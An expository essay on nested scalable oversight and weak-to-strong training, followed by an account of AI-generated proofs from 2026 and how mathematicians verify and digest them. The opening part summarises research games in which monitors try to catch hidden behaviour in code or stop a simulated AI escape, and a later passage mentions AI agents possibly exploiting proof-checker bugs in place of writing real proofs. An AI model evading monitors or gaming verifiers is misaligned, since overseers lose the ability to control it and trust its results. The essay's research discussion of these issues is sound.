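In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) analysed such chains quantitatively in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, testing pairs of language models in four games. In the party game Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret opponent. In Debate, a judge chooses between two sides. In the third game, an auditor tries to find hidden behaviour in code. The fourth is a simulated story in which a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping.

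Engels and colleagues rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the overseer's score is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. Each model gets one score as an overseer and another as an opponent. Engels and colleagues compared both scores with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. As general ability increases, skill at a game should stay flat until the model can play at all, then rise roughly in a straight line, and level off when further gains no longer help.

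For a chain of n steps to succeed, every overseer has to win, so the chance of success is the product

p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ.

More steps make each gap smaller but add more factors to the product. Suppose the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and every extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's skill in either role. Suppose also that the game favours the overseer by 300 points when the two models are equally capable. The formula then gives these results:

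| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 points | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 100 points | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 167 points | 72% | 38% |
| 4 | 200 points | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 260 points | 82% | 13% |

Two steps work better than one, but splitting the chain further makes it worse because each handover carries a fixed risk. However close together the models are, the overseer's lead can't exceed 300 points, so every step fails at least 15 per cent of the time.

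A game that favours the overseer more strongly gives a very different result. If the overseer has a 1,000-point advantage over an equally capable model, and the final model is 2,000 points above the first overseer, oversight succeeds 0.3 per cent of the time with a single step and 91 per cent with ten. Whether small steps are worth taking therefore depends mainly on the size of the overseer's advantage over an equally capable model.

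In the four games, that advantage was modest. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimate success rates of 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for the code audit and 9.4 per cent for the simulated escape. Debate's higher rate is close to chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimates generally fall as the gap widens. For comparison, the paper cites a US standard under which damage to a nuclear reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years.

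Somewhat encouragingly, more capable judges did better in Debate, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the code audit, however, the overseer's opponents gained more from general ability than the overseer did. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from general ability than its opponents do.

The model has several weaknesses. Engels and colleagues measured single contests and multiplied the results, which assumes that success at one step has no effect on the next. But a fault that one overseer misses may also fool its successor. They told models to act as adversaries but did not train them to deceive, and the games are much simpler than real oversight. The linear trends may also not hold for models stronger than those they tested.

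The formula also assumes that once an overseer wins, the model it oversaw becomes a trusted overseer itself. But catching an opponent in a game doesn't make the opponent trustworthy. Developers would still have to correct whatever the overseer found, and the formula leaves out the chance that they fail.

### Weak teachers and chess puzzles

A separate line of experiments, which began at OpenAI, is about training a stronger model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model as a stand-in for a human supervisor and a large one as a stand-in for a more capable AI. For chess, they trained the small model on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions and had it solve another 50,000. They then trained the large model on the small one's answers, mistakes included.

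Researchers measure how much of the performance gap between the two models the student recovers. Suppose the weak teacher solves 40 per cent of puzzles, and the strong student would solve 80 per cent if trained on correct solutions. If the student solves 60 per cent after learning from the teacher, it has recovered half the gap. In chess, students recovered much of the gap when teacher and student were close in ability, but less when they were far apart.

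Burns and colleagues therefore tried a chain. They used the weak model to train a slightly stronger one, then used that model to train the next, and so on, with 50,000 new puzzles at every step. The strongest model did better this way than when it was trained directly by the weakest.

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) later reported the same pattern in chess, with students recovering less of the gap as they became stronger relative to their teacher. On language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. Students rarely recovered more than 20 per cent when predicting which answers people prefer, the task closest to what an overseer has to teach. *Trust Functions* (2026), which also tests on chess puzzles, makes the student's training depend on learning when to trust the weak teacher.

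The chess chain is the most direct evidence that intermediate stages can help a weak supervisor, but it may not involve much explaining. The large models had seen chess games in their original training, and Burns and colleagues note that they were strong at the puzzles before any teaching. The weak teacher may mainly have prompted them to use what they already knew. Every puzzle also had a known best move, which let the researchers check whether the chain was passing on skill or mistakes. That check isn't possible when supervising a model on questions without known answers.

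## The AI proofs of 2026

The chess experiments relied on puzzles with known answers. In mathematics, people can check an answer nobody knew beforehand, because a computer can test every line of a proof written in Lean. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems. In the most famous case, computers confirmed the proof before anyone could explain why the theorem was true.

### Five stages from proof to textbook

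The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, asks what mathematicians want when they try to solve problems. If the goal were only to produce as many solutions as possible, wrong ones would count too. If the solutions also had to be correct, people could still end up with proofs that nobody understands. After several such corrections, he arrives at a pipeline of five stages:

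1. Someone generates a proof.
2. People or computers verify it.
3. Someone writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. The community accepts it, which includes refereeing it and using it in new work.
5. Mathematicians absorb it into the standard theory, find "its right proof rather than its first proof", and teach it to students.

The second stage requires only checking. Most people who survey a result do so during the last two stages. A moving listener depends on the fifth stage, because students learn old results from textbooks.

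Tao expects backlogs because AI speeds up the early stages much more than the late ones. The First Proof project gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Referees passed at least one system's answer for seven of the problems, and the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. But acceptance depends on volunteer referees who get little credit, and authors can't speed it up however good their tools are. Tao therefore expects a backlog of proofs that no one has verified, another of verified proofs that lack a readable account, and a third of published proofs that haven't been worked into the standard theory. By August, a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős already had dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of which no expert had vouched for.

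AI may get better at the third stage too, but Tao warns that a text can be too polished to learn from. When people write up a proof, they usually leave signs of where they struggled. Readers can see from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma where to slow down. If an AI system removes these signs, the routine steps and the hard ones look equally easy. When he was young, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and by working through such papers he came to understand how Bourgain thought. This is one very able reader's experience, and others may have given up on Bourgain. Teachers could test the idea by giving students rough and polished versions of the same proof.

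### Old ideas in a new combination

The Riemann zeta function connects the prime numbers with the complex numbers. (The real part of a complex number a + b√−1 is a.) When s is greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...,

and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex values of s. Its zeros, the values of s for which ζ(s) = 0, determine how unevenly the primes are spread. A zero with real part β can throw off the best simple estimate of the number of primes below x by roughly x^β. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker. It claims only that no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1.

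On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 377 AI-generated results, one of which proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis with 7/8 as the fixed number. Until then, nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. For example, there are about 10^38 primes below 10^40, and the theorem limits the error in estimating their number to around 10^35. The full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to around 10^20.

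Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts. The number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of those ideas were his own, as Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* explains, and others came from Maksym Radziwiłł and colleagues. The people best placed to read the proof were therefore only a step or so away from it. Human experts had worked through it by 19 October, thirteen days after its release.

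Other papers soon built on it. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) goes through OpenAI's argument again and lowers the limit below 7/8. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites at least five follow-ups from October alone.

Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ(i)*, set out to make the proof shorter and easier to read. Ji estimates one sum in two ways. The first gives an upper limit on the whole sum. The second separates out a main term that depends on 1 divided by a related function that has all of the zeta function's zeros. This fraction becomes infinite at each zero. A zero with real part above 599/600 would make the main term grow faster than the upper limit allows, so no such zero exists.

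The theorem is much weaker than OpenAI's. At x = 10^40, an error of x^(599/600) would be larger than the number of primes up to x. But Ji replaces a number system whose special structure OpenAI's proof relied on, which shows that this structure isn't essential to the result. Knowing which parts of an argument can be changed is a good sign that someone has surveyed it.

Follow-up papers are weaker evidence of human understanding now that AI can help write them. Dunn's description is better evidence because Dunn identifies how the main ideas fit together. At least a few specialists seem to have surveyed this proof within two weeks. That is fast for one proof, but at thirteen days per result, a single group would need more than thirteen years to survey all 377. Different specialists can work at the same time, and most of the results are less important, but the calculation shows how easily Tao's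 backlogs could form.

### Simpler proofs within days

The second case concerns 3-SAT, a computer science problem. You get a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and have to decide whether any combination of values satisfies them all. Trying every combination can take 2^n attempts. Researchers had found methods that need only about 1.31^n steps, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time must always grow exponentially with n.

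On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation with a Lean proof. The refutation gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than c^n for every c greater than 1. Anthropic posted another refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

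People usually have to see which parts of a proof are essential before they can simplify it, so some of the people simplifying this one had probably surveyed it within a week, perhaps with help from AI. The last stage of the pipeline will take longer. Computer scientists had shown that many other problems are hard if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Those results have lost their support, and someone has to find out what can replace the hypothesis.

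### Seventeen million lines and no paper

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that track primes sharing a remainder, such as 3, 7, 11 and 19, which all leave 3 when divided by 4. The release consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*), which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). There was no paper; Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

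Computers accepted the proof within hours. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the times. All the files had compiled by 16:43 on the day of the release. By about 18:17, Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether each step follows the rules, had accepted every file. At 19:05 an independently written kernel called nanoda accepted the full proof after less than 28 minutes of work. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

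A bug in a kernel could let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had seen no agent attempt this without being asked to. He had just written a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Con-leche was among the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof.

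The Lean proof takes the idea of small steps about as far as it can go, because a program can check every step. But a person who spent ten seconds on each line would need about 47,000 hours, or almost 24 working years, to read it all, and might agree with every line without seeing why the theorem was true. Several days after the checks, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading Lean user, told The Register that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

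A second proof appeared on the same day. According to Torres, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that readers using AI models had found problems in it. Number theorists could read Masullo's proof, unlike Alpöge's, but they could not yet rely on it as they could on Alpöge's.

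### People still have to read the theorem

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in a particular file, but not that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. For example, someone could change the definition of the zeta function to make a worthless theorem look like the hypothesis.

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. One states the new propositions, and the other proves them by citing theorems from the remaining files. For the zeta function itself, Alpöge used a statement already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory and Lean had examined it. The Lean and Mathlib communities put that statement in a separate file and used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that.

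The statements about Dirichlet L-functions were new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests them by removing one condition at a time. One condition is that the zeros have real part strictly between 0 and 1. The family includes the function (1 − 2^(−s))ζ(s), whose first factor is zero at s ≈ 9.06i. This zero has real part 0, so a statement that included real part 0 would have been false.

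Lean would have caught that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement in it, but it wouldn't have caught one that made the theorem too easy. If Alpöge had accidentally typed "between 1 and 2", where these functions have no zeros, Lean would have accepted a short proof of something true but useless. Only a reader who knows what the hypothesis is supposed to mean would notice. That takes some university mathematics, but far less than the proof does, and the statement is only about twenty lines long.

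When a formal proof comes with a written one, readers also need to know whether the two match. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Torres reports on a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the solution's Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Someone could therefore follow the written argument when the computer has checked a different one.

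### The first two weeks of digestion

Alpöge and his colleagues released three results on 20 November. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked them by how "digested" they were. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, ranked first because people could read it. A stronger Navier–Stokes result ranked second because its strategy was clear but the paper needed more work. The Riemann proof ranked last. Tao expected it to take some time to digest, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask a human author for help.

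A map of the argument, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), was online by the end of that day. It divides the argument into 14 components that lead from one very hard estimate, through a piece of classical analysis, to the theorem.

The estimate concerns a quantity that measures how far the primes depart from their expected pattern. For the ordinary zeta function, this is

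G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y.

Here n runs over the whole numbers up to y, Λ(n) is ln p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. At y = 1,000,000, the sum is about 12 million, and the other terms cancel almost all of it. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, what remains differs from a fixed constant by at most about 46.

Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G(y), and if the zero has real part β, the wave's height grows like y^β. Because the waves swing both up and down, a zero to the right of ½ would eventually push G(y) far above √y, so it is enough to show that this doesn't happen. The proof shows that suitable combinations of such quantities stay below a limit only slightly larger than √y. No lower bound is needed, and the upper bound has to hold only on certain stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), as long as such stretches occur arbitrarily far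 along. A known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out nontrivial zeros to the left of ½ as well.

A number theorist can survey this part, and computers have checked it separately, with the estimate as an assumption. Most of the difficulty is in the estimate, which uses chains of about √x theta lifts. Each lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. For x = 1,000,000, a chain has about a thousand lifts. The atlas links these components to the relevant Lean code, but its creators had checked only some of the links individually. Readers can therefore survey the strategy, but must rely on the computer's check for the hardest part. Even sorting the code by subject is difficult. For the interactive map, an automatic classifier and a language model each assigned files to fields of mathematics, and they agreed only about half the time.

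Rubinstein has been writing a fuller guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first version, from 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two other estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. A reader can follow the argument from these hypotheses to the theorem, but still needs the Lean proof to believe the hypotheses. The guide at least gives mathematicians a numbered list of what remains to be explained.

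On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. By the next day, Rubinstein's checks had confirmed that it proves exactly the same statements, and six kernels had accepted it. Reading the compact edition at ten seconds a line would take about five working weeks instead of 24 years, though shorter code can be denser, so ten seconds may be far too little. A readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one. The shorter proof makes it much more practical to follow every line, but a reader who wants to know why the theorems are true still has to find the main ideas.

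Mathematicians have also begun to explain the proof in person. On 1 December, hundreds of people crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). One lecture can give an expert audience the proof's strategy, but not its details. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. The speed of the first two weeks suggests that the outline may take less time, but nobody knows how long it will take to distill the hard estimate.

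### Is an unreadable proof a proof?

Philosophers have argued about this since computers helped prove the four-colour theorem. People could explain that proof's strategy from the start, but nobody had a full explanation of the Riemann proof when computers verified it.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. Someone who understands a proof has reason to believe the theorem without taking anybody's word for it. Mathematicians' proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, but the standard view is that people can in principle expand them into complete formal arguments, so many regard formal proofs as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

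This explains well why many mathematicians find the Riemann proof unsatisfying, but it is a weaker reason to deny that the Riemann proof is a proof. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves, so nobody has to take Alpöge's word for the result. Mathematicians do have to trust the checking programs, but those who rely on a very long human proof have to trust their colleagues, who make more mistakes.

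Tao takes a position in between. He argues that mathematicians should view a proof no human can explain as incomplete, even if computers have verified it. Authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. By this standard, the Riemann hypothesis is settled but its proof is unfinished. Alpöge would probably not have passed this test in November, since he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Tao's rule seems more useful than a dispute over the word "proof", because it shows what work remains.

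The Lean and Mathlib communities, which certified the Riemann proof, ended their statement by looking forward to explanations of the proof's new ideas. Weinreich (2026), who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, doubts in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that digesting a proof can replace discovering one. Weinreich thinks that people best understand work they have written up themselves, and that reading an AI's argument doesn't build the same understanding.

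One of Weinreich's examples is the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was, roughly, that if a map given by polynomials can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. In the summer of 2026 Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample in three dimensions, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes as a map of degree 7. Anyone can check the counterexample by hand, but seeing where it came from is much harder. Tao posted an explanation on his blog and disclosed that he was reporting thoughts he had obtained from AI. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and is sure to win one game or draw both, but only by relaying each one's moves to the other.

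Weinreich is right that passing on an explanation doesn't show that one understands it. But mathematicians have always learned most of what they know from other people's proofs, so writing a proof can't be the only way to understand it. A test like De Regt's would distinguish someone who had learned the idea from someone who had only passed it on, because only the first could predict what happens when the problem changes.

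### Work in a finished library

If AI eventually produces all the proofs, people may have nothing left to do but understand them. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, describes a thought experiment by the mathematician Daniel Litt in which a library contains every possible proof, so nobody can write a new one. Litt thinks mathematicians would be excited and start work immediately. "The job now is to try to understand things," he says, and the library wouldn't change that.

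In August, Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, imagined a future in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI is far better at mathematics than people. He blamed the way universities and journals work, and thought this outcome plausible if they don't adapt. His *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), published in September, argued that people can deepen their understanding even as new mathematics depends on it less, but that this requires institutions that reward understanding. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, suggest judging mathematicians more by talks, discussions and oral examinations. This would help identify people who can explain a result, now that a paper no longer shows that its author can.

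The library also leaves out the methods people might develop while working on an unsolved problem. Five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated answer could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers can already simulate fluids without the theorem, so much of the problem's value was in the methods it might lead to. Thurston's early work on foliations had a similar effect, since people left the field even though interesting questions remained.

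Tao has also looked for ways to use AI that add to people's understanding. In October, while researchers were studying new arguments that rule out Siegel zeros (hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions very close to 1), he posted a sketch of a proof. The next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026), he invited readers to explore such arguments through the tenth discriminant problem. Mathematicians have known the answer since the 1960s, so participants can concentrate on how the new arguments work.
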